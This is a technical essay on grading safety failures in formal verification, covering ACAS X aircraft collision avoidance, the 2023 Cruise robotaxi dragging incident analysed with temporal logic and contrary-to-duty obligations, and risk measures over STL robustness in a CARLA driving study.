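All large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its designers wrote its rules by hand and assumed that pilots would respond in a standard way. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after both descended, one pilot obeying TCAS and the other an air traffic controller. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the first pilot, but its rules did not allow this.

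*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS. ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. The states contain the positions and velocities of both aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories. The transition probabilities allow for random changes of course and for slow or unresponsive pilots. There is a large penalty for an NMAC and a small one for issuing an alert, reversing an advisory, or demanding a faster climb or descent.

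The optimisation starts at the moment of potential collision and works backwards. For each state one step earlier, it calculates the expected penalty of every advisory and keeps the advisory with the lowest, then does the same for the step before that. This produces a table that the onboard system reads once a second.

ACAS X therefore weighs the probability of an NMAC against the drawbacks of alerts, rather than minimising that probability alone. The designers need this trade-off because TCAS often alerts pilots who are flying normally and safely. In simulations, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.048, compared with 0.090 for TCAS, and issued 40% fewer alerts overall, but it issued 38% more during approaches to parallel runways, which its model did not represent.

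### Model checking the controller

In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) rebuilt an early version of ACAS X from its published description and checked it against PCTL formulas. Their model begins 40 seconds before two aircraft reach the same horizontal position, and an NMAC occurs if they are within 100 feet vertically at that moment. Each state records the height difference, both climb rates, the last advisory and whether the pilot is following it. A pilot who has not yet responded to an ordinary advisory starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second. The model had 4.8 million states at the lowest resolution, which was too many for PRISM, so they wrote their own model checker.

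The query P=? [ F NMAC ] gave a probability of 6.92 × 10⁻⁴ from the worst starting state. Under the assumption that the pilot always responds immediately, the highest probability fell to 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the remaining risk in the model therefore comes from slow or unresponsive pilots.

Likely failures also include encounters in which the pilot responds promptly. In one, the equipped aircraft is climbing steeply towards an intruder that unexpectedly starts to climb too. ACAS X orders a descent just as the intruder's climb begins to slow. The aircraft end up 100 feet apart vertically, just close enough to count as an NMAC, so the model penalizes the run as heavily as a collision.

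A second query looked for states in which ACAS X is certain to give no advisory although the probability of an NMAC is above 10%. Such states exist in roughly the last 12 seconds when the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically, but the probability of reaching one is at most 0.3% from any starting state. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute the missing advisories to the costs used to build the controller.

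The flat penalty for an NMAC probably contributes to this. In the model, an ordinary climb advisory accelerates the aircraft at a quarter of g until it climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds with four seconds left, an aircraft in level flight gains about 60 feet. That would often be enough to avoid hitting an intruder at the same height, but the encounter would still count as an NMAC. The controller would therefore incur the penalty for alerting without avoiding the penalty for the NMAC.

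When von Essen and Giannakopoulou kept the original weights but built the controller on a finer grid, the probability of an NMAC unexpectedly rose. With more precise information, the new controller issued fewer alerts, which gave it a better total score despite the higher NMAC probability. They then searched for weights that would improve on the original controller in every respect. The resulting controller had a 14% lower probability of an NMAC at the same resolution, with almost the same number of alerts. At a still finer resolution the reduction was 20%, but the controller issued slightly more alerts than the original.

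These results depend on a model in which the intruder's climb rate changes at random. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer point out that earlier analyses of such systems severely restricted how the intruder could manoeuvre, which limits what those analyses guarantee in real encounters.

### How often a near miss becomes a collision

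If all collisions are equally bad, the conditional severity of NMACs is proportional to P(collision | NMAC), the probability that an NMAC is an actual collision. Aviation researchers traditionally put this probability at 0.1. In *White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling* (2008), Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues list this figure as an assumption to re-examine. According to Weinert and colleagues, a 2010 study by Kochenderfer, Griffith and Olszta used wireframe models of aircraft and found that the true value was probably lower, often much lower. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis, uses about 0.005, defining a collision as a horizontal distance below 10 metres.

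Weinert and colleagues estimate the fraction for small drones from their dimensions. They treat two drones as colliding if the horizontal miss distance is less than their average wingspan and the vertical miss distance is less than their average height. Wingspans range from 1 to 25 feet and heights from 0.5 to 12 feet.

In the simplest case, every size and every miss distance is equally likely. In a zone of 50 by 15 feet, the drones' average wingspan of 13 feet is 26% of the horizontal limit, and their average height of 6.25 feet is 42% of the vertical limit. The chance of a collision within the zone is the product of these percentages, about 11%. In the ordinary zone of 500 by 100 feet, the same drones would collide in only 0.16% of NMACs.

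This method treats each drone as a solid block, which overstates the risk. Assuming that miss distances are evenly spread may overstate it too. Kuchar and colleagues examined radar data on 21,615 encounters in which aircraft passed within 0.35 nautical miles of each other. If all distances up to that limit had been equally likely, 23.4% of the encounters would have been within 500 feet horizontally, but only 14.2% were. If the same trend continues at distances under 500 feet, collisions are also rarer than an even spread implies.

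### When a policy can change how close the aircraft come

The air taxi study estimates the number of collisions by multiplying the number of NMACs by 0.005 and by a risk ratio for ACAS X. This assumes that an NMAC is equally likely to be a collision with or without ACAS X. That is the equal-severity condition, under which ranking by probability of violation is safe.

TCAS's risk ratio for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) is 1.87 times that of ACAS X, so ACAS X also has fewer collisions unless its NMACs are more than 1.87 times as likely as TCAS's to be collisions.

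A system can change that likelihood only if it can control the separation precisely enough. Weinert and colleagues cite a 1983 standard that required reported altitudes to be accurate within 125 feet 95% of the time. If the errors of two aircraft are independent and normally distributed, the error in their vertical separation has a standard deviation of about 90 feet, nearly as large as the zone's vertical limit.

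The table compares a system that leaves two aircraft on course to meet at the same altitude with one that aims for a vertical separation of 90 feet. Under the table's assumptions, the aircraft cross at the same horizontal position and each is 30 feet tall, so they collide if their vertical separation is below 30 feet.

| Standard deviation | Intended separation | P(NMAC) | P(collision) | Collisions per NMAC |
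|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ft | 0 ft | 73% | 26% | 36% |
| 90 ft | 90 ft | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| 20 ft | 0 ft | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| 20 ft | 90 ft | 69% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With the larger error, how close the aircraft come inside the zone is mostly chance, and the fraction of NMACs that are collisions hardly depends on the separation the system aims for. With the smaller error, aiming for 90 feet prevents nearly all collisions but fewer than a third of NMACs. More accurate positioning therefore weakens the case for treating all NMACs alike, although slow or unpredictable pilots strengthen it because they make the actual separation vary more.

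A collision avoidance system can also make the NMACs that still occur more severe. Kuchar and colleagues studied encounters in which a pilot manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, or an intruder without TCAS moves in the same direction as the equipped aircraft, and TCAS fails to reverse its advice in time. They warn that such events might bring aircraft closer together vertically than they would be by chance, although they had no data to test this. Crossing advisories, which send one aircraft through the other's altitude, carry a similar danger if there is too little time to complete the crossing. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) found a very unlikely encounter in which ACAS X issued crossing advisories nine seconds before an NMAC, while TCAS alerted earlier and avoided the NMAC.

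Induced NMACs could therefore be more dangerous than unresolved ones. For example, if 1,000 encounters would be NMACs without a system, and the system leaves 40 unresolved and induces another 8, its risk ratio is 0.048. If 5% of ordinary NMACs and 20% of induced ones are collisions, the system reduces the expected number of collisions from 50 to 3.6, a ratio of 0.072. The system is still very good, but it leaves 50% more collisions than the risk ratio implies.

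Weinert and colleagues calculated their collision fractions only for encounters without avoidance manoeuvres. They recommend repeating the calculation with these manoeuvres and detailed aircraft models. That would directly test the equal-severity condition.

### Why the field accepts harmless failures

If the traditional figure of 0.1 is an upper limit, at least nine in ten NMACs hurt nobody. One reason to count them anyway is that estimating their probability takes fewer simulations than estimating the probability of a collision. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou needed about 39 million simulated encounters to estimate the probability of an NMAC to within about 2%. Estimating the probability of a collision equally well would take ten times as many if one NMAC in ten were a collision, and 200 times as many at the air taxi study's figure. NMACs are also easier to simulate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance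 Systems* (2025), a survey, notes that a simulator can treat aircraft as points, because detecting an NMAC doesn't require knowing their shapes.

The old definition of "critical" gives a better reason. If only luck kept two aircraft apart, the avoidance system failed even though they didn't collide. This argument is strong, but much less so when the system can control the separation inside the zone.

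Rewarding ever greater separation also has drawbacks. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that a system tuned to maximise distance could steer an aircraft into conflict with a third aircraft, and that large deviations add to the workload of pilots and controllers. These drawbacks justify a flat score only outside the NMAC zone. Inside it, designers could weight each near miss by the probability that aircraft of that size would collide at that distance, which Weinert and colleagues already calculate for drones. For the much wider "well clear" zone, *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) uses a graded score that distinguishes brief, shallow intrusions from long, deep ones, but it still counts NMACs as yes or no.

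The definition also does not account for how many people are at risk. Weinert and colleagues note that it is the same for two light aircraft at 3,000 feet and two large cargo aircraft at 30,000 feet. This has little effect on a comparison of two systems if both face the same encounters and protect every type of aircraft about equally well. But a system that protected light aircraft better and airliners worse than another could have a better risk ratio and still result in more deaths.

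### Smaller zones for drones

The usual NMAC zone is far too large for encounters between small drones. Weinert and colleagues simulated about 300,000 of these encounters, and 76.8% were NMACs by the usual definition. Only 9.1% came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, the smallest of three zones they propose. They chose the sizes so that an NMAC would have about a 10% chance of being a collision, the traditional assumption for crewed aircraft. A larger zone would be more cautious but would make drones take more detours.

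Researchers have not settled on one definition of an NMAC. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) counts one whenever two small drones pass within 100 metres horizontally. That is more than six times the horizontal limit of Weinert and colleagues' smallest zone, so the two definitions would give very different counts for the same traffic. The drones in the 2026 study follow fixed routes and avoid each other only by changing speed, so their controllers directly affect the horizontal miss distance, whereas TCAS advisories are purely vertical.

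*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) uses risk ratios to compare ways of choosing an avoidance manoeuvre when a delivery drone meets a crewed aircraft. It considers cases where the uncertainty about the closest point of approach is about as large as the distance the drone can move before the aircraft reach that point. Luck would then still largely determine how close the two aircraft come.

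Weinert and colleagues exclude drones that carry people, animals or safety-critical cargo such as lifesaving medical supplies. This restriction keeps some of the worst collisions out of scope, although their failure event does not measure severity.

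## The 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash and what happens after a violation

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model of an aircraft encounter ends at the moment the two aircraft could collide. But a road vehicle that has just hit somebody can do a lot more harm, depending on what it does next. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it.

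Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from the two reports and drew safety lessons that neither firm was asked to draw.

### From the first impact to the final stop

The pedestrian crossed the robotaxi's lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there without braking first and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The table counts seconds from the robotaxi's first contact with her.

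| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, with the robotaxi about 21.5 feet short of the point of contact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, travelling at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
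| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Between 1.83 and 8.8 seconds the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been soon enough, since the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman relies on this calculation and adds that the robotaxi had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could cross, but did not treat this as a warning.

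The crash began when a driver hit a pedestrian and fled. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objects that the common shorthand for it, "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian," leaves out that driver.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how likely an injury was, partly from the type of object and the side of the car it had hit, and chose a stopping manoeuvre to match. It treated anything other than a large object or a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user. So although the software was no longer tracking the pedestrian as a person, Exponent found that this did not affect what the robotaxi did after the impact.

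The side of the car did matter, because the protocol prescribed a milder response to a side impact than an emergency stop. The robotaxi was to pull over to the outermost lane and stop there. Just before contact, the pedestrian was so low and close that the robotaxi's lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off to find a better place to stop.

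The robotaxi was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a state in which an automated vehicle can safely end its trip early. Koopman points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal, because the standard that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling out of traffic makes sense after a breakdown, but it is dangerous when somebody may be under the car.

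A fault check designed for something else ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body interfered with the wheels, causing one to turn out of sync with the others, and the software classified this as a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the robotaxi was already pulling over.

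In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The software could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed an inquiry by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Cruise stated that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise has since closed down.

### The crash as a trace

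The robotaxi's trace violates the property "never collide", or G ¬collision, at time 0, and the trace up to that moment is a bad prefix. After stopping at 1.78 seconds, the robotaxi could have stayed still until help arrived, dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, or dragged her 100 feet. All three traces violate the property, so each scores 0.

The automaton that a model checker uses for this property shows how the indifference arises. It reads the trace one state at a time and has two states of its own:

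- It starts in *safe*, and stays there as long as there is no collision.
- At the first collision it moves to *violated*, and it stays there whatever happens next.

To find the best policy, the model checker pairs each state s of the vehicle with a state of the automaton, and computes the highest probability of satisfying the property from each pair. Once the automaton is in *violated*, this probability is 0 for every s. The value of taking an action a there is

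Σ P(s′ | s, a) × 0 = 0,

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Every action gets the same value, so every action is optimal. An optimiser may brake, accelerate or reverse, and no choice is a mistake by its own standard.

In practice, something has to break the tie. If the designer's second objective is to keep traffic moving, pulling over ranks above staying still, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks other vehicles. Cruise was under pressure to keep traffic moving, since its stranded robotaxis had blocked streets in the months before the crash.

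If the recall update changed only what a car does after a collision, the old and new software have the same probability of never colliding, so ranking them by satisfaction probability can't distinguish them either.

The crash shows what G ¬collision omits, but it is not evidence that such a formula caused the crash, because no source shows that Cruise designed the robotaxi from one. Cruise redacted much of Exponent's analysis, but the legible parts describe learned predictions of how road users will move and a separate protocol for what to do after a collision. That protocol graded collisions by the likelihood of injury, which G ¬collision does not do, and it failed because the software had the facts of the collision wrong.

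### A second duty for when the first has failed

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, has a standard remedy for this omission: the contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when somebody has broken another obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a medicine cabinet that ought to be full. If it isn't, somebody ought to order more medicine.

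Laws contain many such duties. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds one in Article 20 of that Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk AI system that breaks the rules to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The second duty can also fall on a different party from the first. The police report on the San Francisco crash cited the Nissan's driver for failing to yield to a pedestrian and, separately, for violating the law on what drivers must do after an accident that injures someone. A driver who hit her but stayed to help would have faced only the first charge.

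For the robotaxi, the first duty is G ¬contact, where "contact" is true at the moment the car first touches a person. A second duty could be that after any contact the car must brake to a stop, and then stay still until somebody has confirmed that nobody is under it or close to it:

G (contact → (braking U (still W clear))).

The "weak until" formula p W q requires p to hold until q does, or forever if q never does, so a car that nobody clears has to stay where it is. The real trace violates this requirement at 1.83 seconds, when the robotaxi accelerates without clearance. A trace in which the robotaxi waits for the emergency services satisfies it. When responders arrived, about eight minutes after the crash, they asked the remote operators to keep the car in place.

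The second duty needs to be chosen carefully. The real trace satisfies "After a collision, reach a stable stop", or G (contact → F stopped), because the robotaxi stopped twice. "After a collision, get back to touching nobody" is worse, because a car could satisfy it by driving off the pedestrian. In other systems, the designer may want a quick return to the original condition, and a recovery deadline is then a natural second duty. After this crash, however, the car had to do something different from what the first duty required.

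The robotaxi should also stay still after an impact whether or not a court would find Cruise at fault. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) separates duties that apply whenever some condition fails from duties that make up for an actual breach of the rules, and the first kind suits the robotaxi better.

### Why joining the two properties restores nothing

An engineer might now join the two duties with "and" and maximise the probability of satisfying both. The table shows the result.

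| Trace | First duty | Second duty | First and second | First or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | true | true | true | true |
| Contact, then stays still | false | true | false | true |
| Contact, then drags | false | false | false | false |

A trace without contact satisfies the second duty automatically, because that duty applies only after contact. Any trace that satisfies the first duty therefore satisfies both, and any trace that breaks the first duty fails the conjunction whatever follows. The conjunction is thus true of exactly the same traces as the first duty alone, so it has the same satisfaction probability under every policy. Maximizing that probability still doesn't favor any action over another once the car has hit someone.

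Joining the two duties with "or" loses the other distinction. "First or second" is true of the same traces as the second duty alone, so hitting a pedestrian and then waiting scores as well as never hitting her. A single formula is either true or false of a trace, so it can't distinguish all three grades of conduct: never hitting her, hitting her and then waiting, and hitting her and not waiting.

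Governatori runs into both problems with an invented privacy law. The law forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but allows the defence that the information was destroyed unread. A literal translation of the second rule begins "if collection never happens, and it happens", because G describes what occurs, not what ought to occur. No trace can meet this condition, so the formula is true of every trace and requires nothing. He then defines a new operator that is true if nobody ever breaks the first duty, or if somebody breaks it and makes amends. In his informal table he calls the second case only "weakly compliant", but the operator is true in both cases, much as "or" would be.

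### Keeping three grades

The remedy is to leave the two properties separate and combine their probabilities. Give a trace without contact a utility of 1, a trace with contact followed by dragging a utility of 0, and a trace with contact after which the car stays still a utility of w. Let P₁ and P₂ be the satisfaction probabilities of the first and second duties. Since every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, the probability of the middle grade is P₂ − P₁, and the expected utility is

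P₁ + w(P₂ − P₁) = (1 − w)P₁ + wP₂.

A model checker can compute both probabilities, and the only new input is w. The setup is the same as the office manager's random specification, with the second duty drawn with probability w and the first otherwise. Designers could instead rank the duties in strict priority, as some do with traffic rules, but then even the smallest gain on the first duty outweighs any loss on the second.

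Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a car makes contact in 1 of every 1,000 runs of a dangerous scenario. The car breaks the second duty after 40% of contacts with the old software and after 1% with the new. P₁ is 0.999 for both, while P₂ is 0.9996 for the old software and 0.99999 for the new. The new software now ranks higher for any w above 0.

Setting a minimum probability instead of using a score can also mislead. P₂ can never be lower than P₁, so a requirement of P₂ ≥ 0.999 would pass software that dragged the pedestrian after every contact. Contacts are so rare that what follows them hardly affects a probability measured from the start of the run. The useful figure is the probability of obeying the second duty from the moment of contact, which is 60% for the old software and 99% for the new.

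*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* checks second duties in this way, using the example of a drone that carries a heart for transplant through high winds. The drone's first duty is to reach a checkpoint at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If it slips towards a playground instead, it must return to its starting point at the following step with probability at least 0.6. The researchers forced the drone into the slip and ran the check from there. Testers could similarly start simulations of a driving system just after an impact.

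With only two grades of failure, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet scores the same as dragging her 100 feet, because the robotaxi has broken both duties once it starts to drag her. A third duty, to stop at any sign of resistance, would separate these cases. Each further duty in the chain adds one grade, but none measures how badly the first impact hurt her.

### Getting a machine to follow the second duty

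Writing the duty down doesn't guarantee that a system will learn it. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, trains agents with a fixed penalty for every action that a theorem prover finds to be forbidden. Suppose an agent can do a, b or c. It ought to do a, and if it doesn't, it ought to do b. Because it can take only one action at a time, the duty to do a makes both b and c forbidden, so the agent gets the same penalty for b, the fallback, as for c. A heavier penalty wouldn't help, since Neufeld proves that changing the penalty's size doesn't affect which policies count as most compliant. Neufeld suggests penalties that depend on how much of the rule system an action violates.

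A planner can also apply the second duty directly. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a grid of nine cells. The cube must stay out of the centre cell, and if it gets in anyway, the planner's goal changes to the nearest legal cell. When a new rule introduced mid-run left the cube in violation, applying the second duty corrected the violation without lowering the arm's task completion rate. Their main measure of obedience can't show this benefit because it counts a run as a failure as soon as any part of the cube enters the centre cell.

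Like the robotaxi, the arm applied its rules to its own estimate of the situation, which could be wrong. One version of the planner rejected any action it predicted to be illegal, yet the cube still entered the centre cell in 35.3% of runs. Allowing for errors in the predicted position cut this to 11.3%.

For the robotaxi, the choice of what triggers the post-collision response matters at least as much as better sensors. Cruise's protocol made the response depend on which side of the car had hit the pedestrian, and the software got the side wrong. It did correctly detect a collision with something other than a large vehicle. A requirement to stay stopped after any such collision would have kept the car still, though it would also block some lanes after harmless bumps. Koopman considers a short wait for remote assistance worth the blocked lanes.

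## Four simulated driving controllers compared by distance from violation

Signal temporal logic (STL) can grade a trace on a continuous scale without a separate duty for each grade. Its formulas describe measured quantities, such as distance or speed, and its operators have time limits. For example, G[0,5] means "at every moment in the next five seconds", and F[0,5] means "at some moment in the next five seconds". A trace still satisfies or violates the formula, but it also gets a robustness value, which measures how far the trace is from the boundary between satisfaction and violation.

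The rules for computing robustness follow the structure of the formula. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives them in a simple form:

- "v is at least c" scores v − c, and "v is at most c" scores c − v.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score in the time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

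"Not" reverses the sign. Suppose the office robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the top stair for four seconds and get within 0.5 metres of its goal during that time.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the stair (m) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Score, distance − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Distance to the goal (m) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
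| Score, 0.5 − distance | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

"Always" gives 0.1 for the stair, "eventually" gives 0.3 for the goal, and "and" gives 0.1 for the whole formula. The robot satisfies the specification, but only by 10 centimetres. If its closest distance to the stair had been 0.3 metres, the score would have been −0.2 and the trace would have violated the specification.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

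A controller's robustness varies from run to run, so comparing two controllers means comparing two distributions. In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) define loss as the negative of robustness and summarise it with measures from finance. Value-at-risk at level β is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least β. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in the worst 1 − β of cases. The example below compares two controllers using made-up losses.

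| | Controller X | Controller Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in 90% of runs | 1 | 1 |
| Loss in 9% of runs | 2 | 2 |
| Loss in 1% of runs | 3 | 100 |
| Value-at-risk, level 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, level 0.9 | 2.1 | 11.8 |

Value-at-risk is the same for both controllers, and would still be the same if Y's worst loss were a million. Conditional value-at-risk includes the worst loss in its average, so it ranks Y as much riskier.

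Value-at-risk is also similar to a satisfaction probability. If it is −0.3 at level 0.9, the robustness is at least 0.3 in at least 90% of runs. A satisfaction probability is how often the system keeps to a chosen limit, whereas value-at-risk gives the limit that the system keeps to with a chosen frequency.

In *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020) object that value-at-risk can also make two risks together look worse than the sum of their separate values. For example, suppose two independent faults each have a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. Each has a value-at-risk of 0 at level 0.95, but there is a 7.8% chance that at least one causes a loss, so together they have a value-at-risk of 100.

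### The CARLA study

Lindemann and colleagues trained four neural networks to steer a car through a double left turn at 20 km/h in the driving simulator CARLA. Two of the networks imitate CARLA's built-in controller. The other two use control barrier functions, which define a set of safe states that the steering should keep the car in. One network of each type receives the full state of the car. The other imitation network receives only part of the state, and the other barrier network uses camera images to estimate how far the car is from its path.

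Each controller drove 1,000 runs. The car started up to 1 metre off its path and up to 0.4 radians off its direction, and the researchers added random noise to the steering. They then scored every run on five specifications:

1. The car is always within 2.25 metres of the path.
2. After the first 10 seconds, the car is always within 2.25 metres of the path.
3. At some point in the first 5 seconds, the car comes within 1.25 metres of the path and stays there for 5 seconds.
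4. After the first 10 seconds, whenever the car is 1.25 metres or more off the path, it gets back within 1.25 metres in at most 5 seconds and stays there for 5 seconds.
5. Whenever the car is 1.25 metres or more off the path, it turns back towards the path within 2 seconds and keeps doing so for 1 second.

In STL the third is F[0,5] G[0,5] (|e| ≤ 1.25), where e is the distance from the path.

A sample of 1,000 runs may be unrepresentative, so Lindemann and colleagues report upper bounds on risk that are meant to hold with 99% confidence. For value-at-risk, they raise the level by √(ln 200 / 2,000), or about 0.051. The bound at level 0.85 is therefore the loss that about 90% of the observed runs did not exceed. The table shows the results for the two controllers with full information. Lower losses are better, and a negative loss means the run stayed some distance from violation.

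| Specification | Satisfied: imitation | Satisfied: barrier | Value-at-risk (0.85): imitation | Value-at-risk (0.85): barrier | Mean loss: imitation | Mean loss: barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.3% | −0.168 | 0.135 | −0.248 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 100% | −0.168 | −0.944 | −0.254 | −0.810 |
| 3 | 100% | 99.8% | −0.584 | −0.157 | −0.652 | −0.297 |
| 4 | 70.3% | 97.4% | 0.088 | −0.015 | 0.127 | 0.129 |
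| 5 | 100% | 100% | −0.580 | −0.470 | −0.517 | −0.553 |

The two controllers with partial information did worse on every specification. The barrier version satisfied the third specification in 83% of runs, and every other result for the two controllers was 51% or lower.

The first two rows show when the full-information controllers fail. The barrier controller never exceeds 2.25 metres after the first 10 seconds, so all its violations of the first specification happen before then. Every imitation run that exceeds the limit does so after 10 seconds.

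### Does risk change the ranking?

In this study, value-at-risk never reverses satisfaction probability's ordering of any two of the four controllers at any reported level. It does separate the two full-information controllers on the fifth specification, which both satisfied in every run. The imitation controller is less risky than the barrier controller at levels 0.85 and 0.9 but riskier at 0.95. Lindemann and colleagues attribute the switch to a long tail in the imitation controller's losses.

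The figures at 0.95 need some caution because the published formula yields no finite bound there from 1,000 runs. It raises 0.95 by 0.051, which gives more than 1, and no loss can have more than 100% of runs at or below it. The reported figures seem to be the worst observed losses, or close to them. On the third specification, the barrier controller failed in only two runs, yet its figure at 0.95 is a positive loss of 0.063. The switch on the fifth specification may therefore depend on a few runs. The imitation controller is still ahead there at 0.9, where the bound is about the 95th percentile of observed losses.

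The mean does reverse a ranking. On the first specification, the barrier controller breaks the limit more than five times as often as the imitation controller but has the lower mean loss, although the 99% intervals for the two means overlap, so the difference could be chance. Staying well inside the limit lowers the mean, and the barrier controller's wider margins on good runs outweigh its extra violations. This makes the mean a poor measure of harm, since a wide margin on one run does not help someone hit on another. Expected harm avoids this problem because wider margins on good runs do not lower it.

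Conditional value-at-risk would tell us the most about the tail of the three measures, but Lindemann and colleagues drop it after the first specification because the estimates are too imprecise. Their method adds a safety margin of about 1.53 to each estimate, which puts the imitation controller's upper bound at 1.436, above the 1.25 at which they had capped losses. Without the margin, the estimates are −0.09 for the imitation controller and 0.29 for the barrier controller, which ranks the two in the same order as their satisfaction probabilities. By the formula for the margin, reducing it to 0.1 would take about 233,000 runs per controller.

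### Which violations the score grades

The paper defines robustness in two ways, which treat violations very differently. One of them, the robustness degree, is the distance from a trace to the set of violating traces. A violating trace is already in that set, so its distance is zero however bad the violation is. A risk measure based on the robustness degree therefore grades near misses by how close they come to violation, but treats all violations alike.

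Lindemann, Matni and Pappas deliberately chose an unsigned distance in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2022), the paper on which the CARLA study builds. A signed distance would be negative for violating traces, and its size would indicate how robustly the trace satisfies the opposite of the specification. They wanted to know how robustly a system satisfies the specification itself. Their choice is reasonable for finding out how much disturbance a system can take before it fails, but it leaves out what happens after the failure.

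The robustness degree is hard to compute, so both papers replace it with the signed score from the minimum and maximum rules. The signed score is never higher than the robustness degree, so using it never underestimates the risk. It also distinguishes larger violations from smaller ones. The CARLA figures must come from this score, because they include losses as high as 1.25, and the robustness degree can't produce a loss above zero.

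Lindemann and colleagues cut the score off at −1.25, so on the first specification a car 3.5 metres from its path scores the same as one 10 metres away. Beyond 3.5 metres, larger deviations no longer lower the score, so it can favour gambles that risk them, as a pass-or-fail limit can. They also allow a cost function that converts low robustness into a monetary cost. Any such function would assign the same cost to every violation if it were applied to the robustness degree.

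### Distance is not harm

Even the signed score measures only how far a trace is from the boundary. In the first specification, 2.5 metres to the left of the path counts the same as 2.5 metres to the right, although one side might have oncoming traffic and the other an empty verge. The simulator recorded which runs ended in a collision with an obstacle, but the risk figures don't use this.

Formulas that combine different quantities cause a further problem. The fifth specification includes a distance in metres and an angle in radians, and the rules compare them as plain numbers. A score of −0.3 could mean the car is pointing 0.3 radians the wrong way, or that it is 0.3 metres past the point where the rule begins to apply.

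*Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) has an example in which this hides most of a violation. The requirement limits an engine to 4,650 revolutions per minute whenever the throttle is between 0% and 100% and the brake is within its range. In one simulated run, the engine exceeds the limit by about 115 revolutions per minute while the throttle is at 96.31%. "If the inputs are in range, the speed is within the limit" is equivalent to "an input is out of range, or the speed is within the limit", so the run's score is the larger of −3.69 and about −115, which is −3.69. That score measures how close the throttle was to leaving its range, where the requirement would no longer apply, even though a real throttle cannot open beyond 100%.

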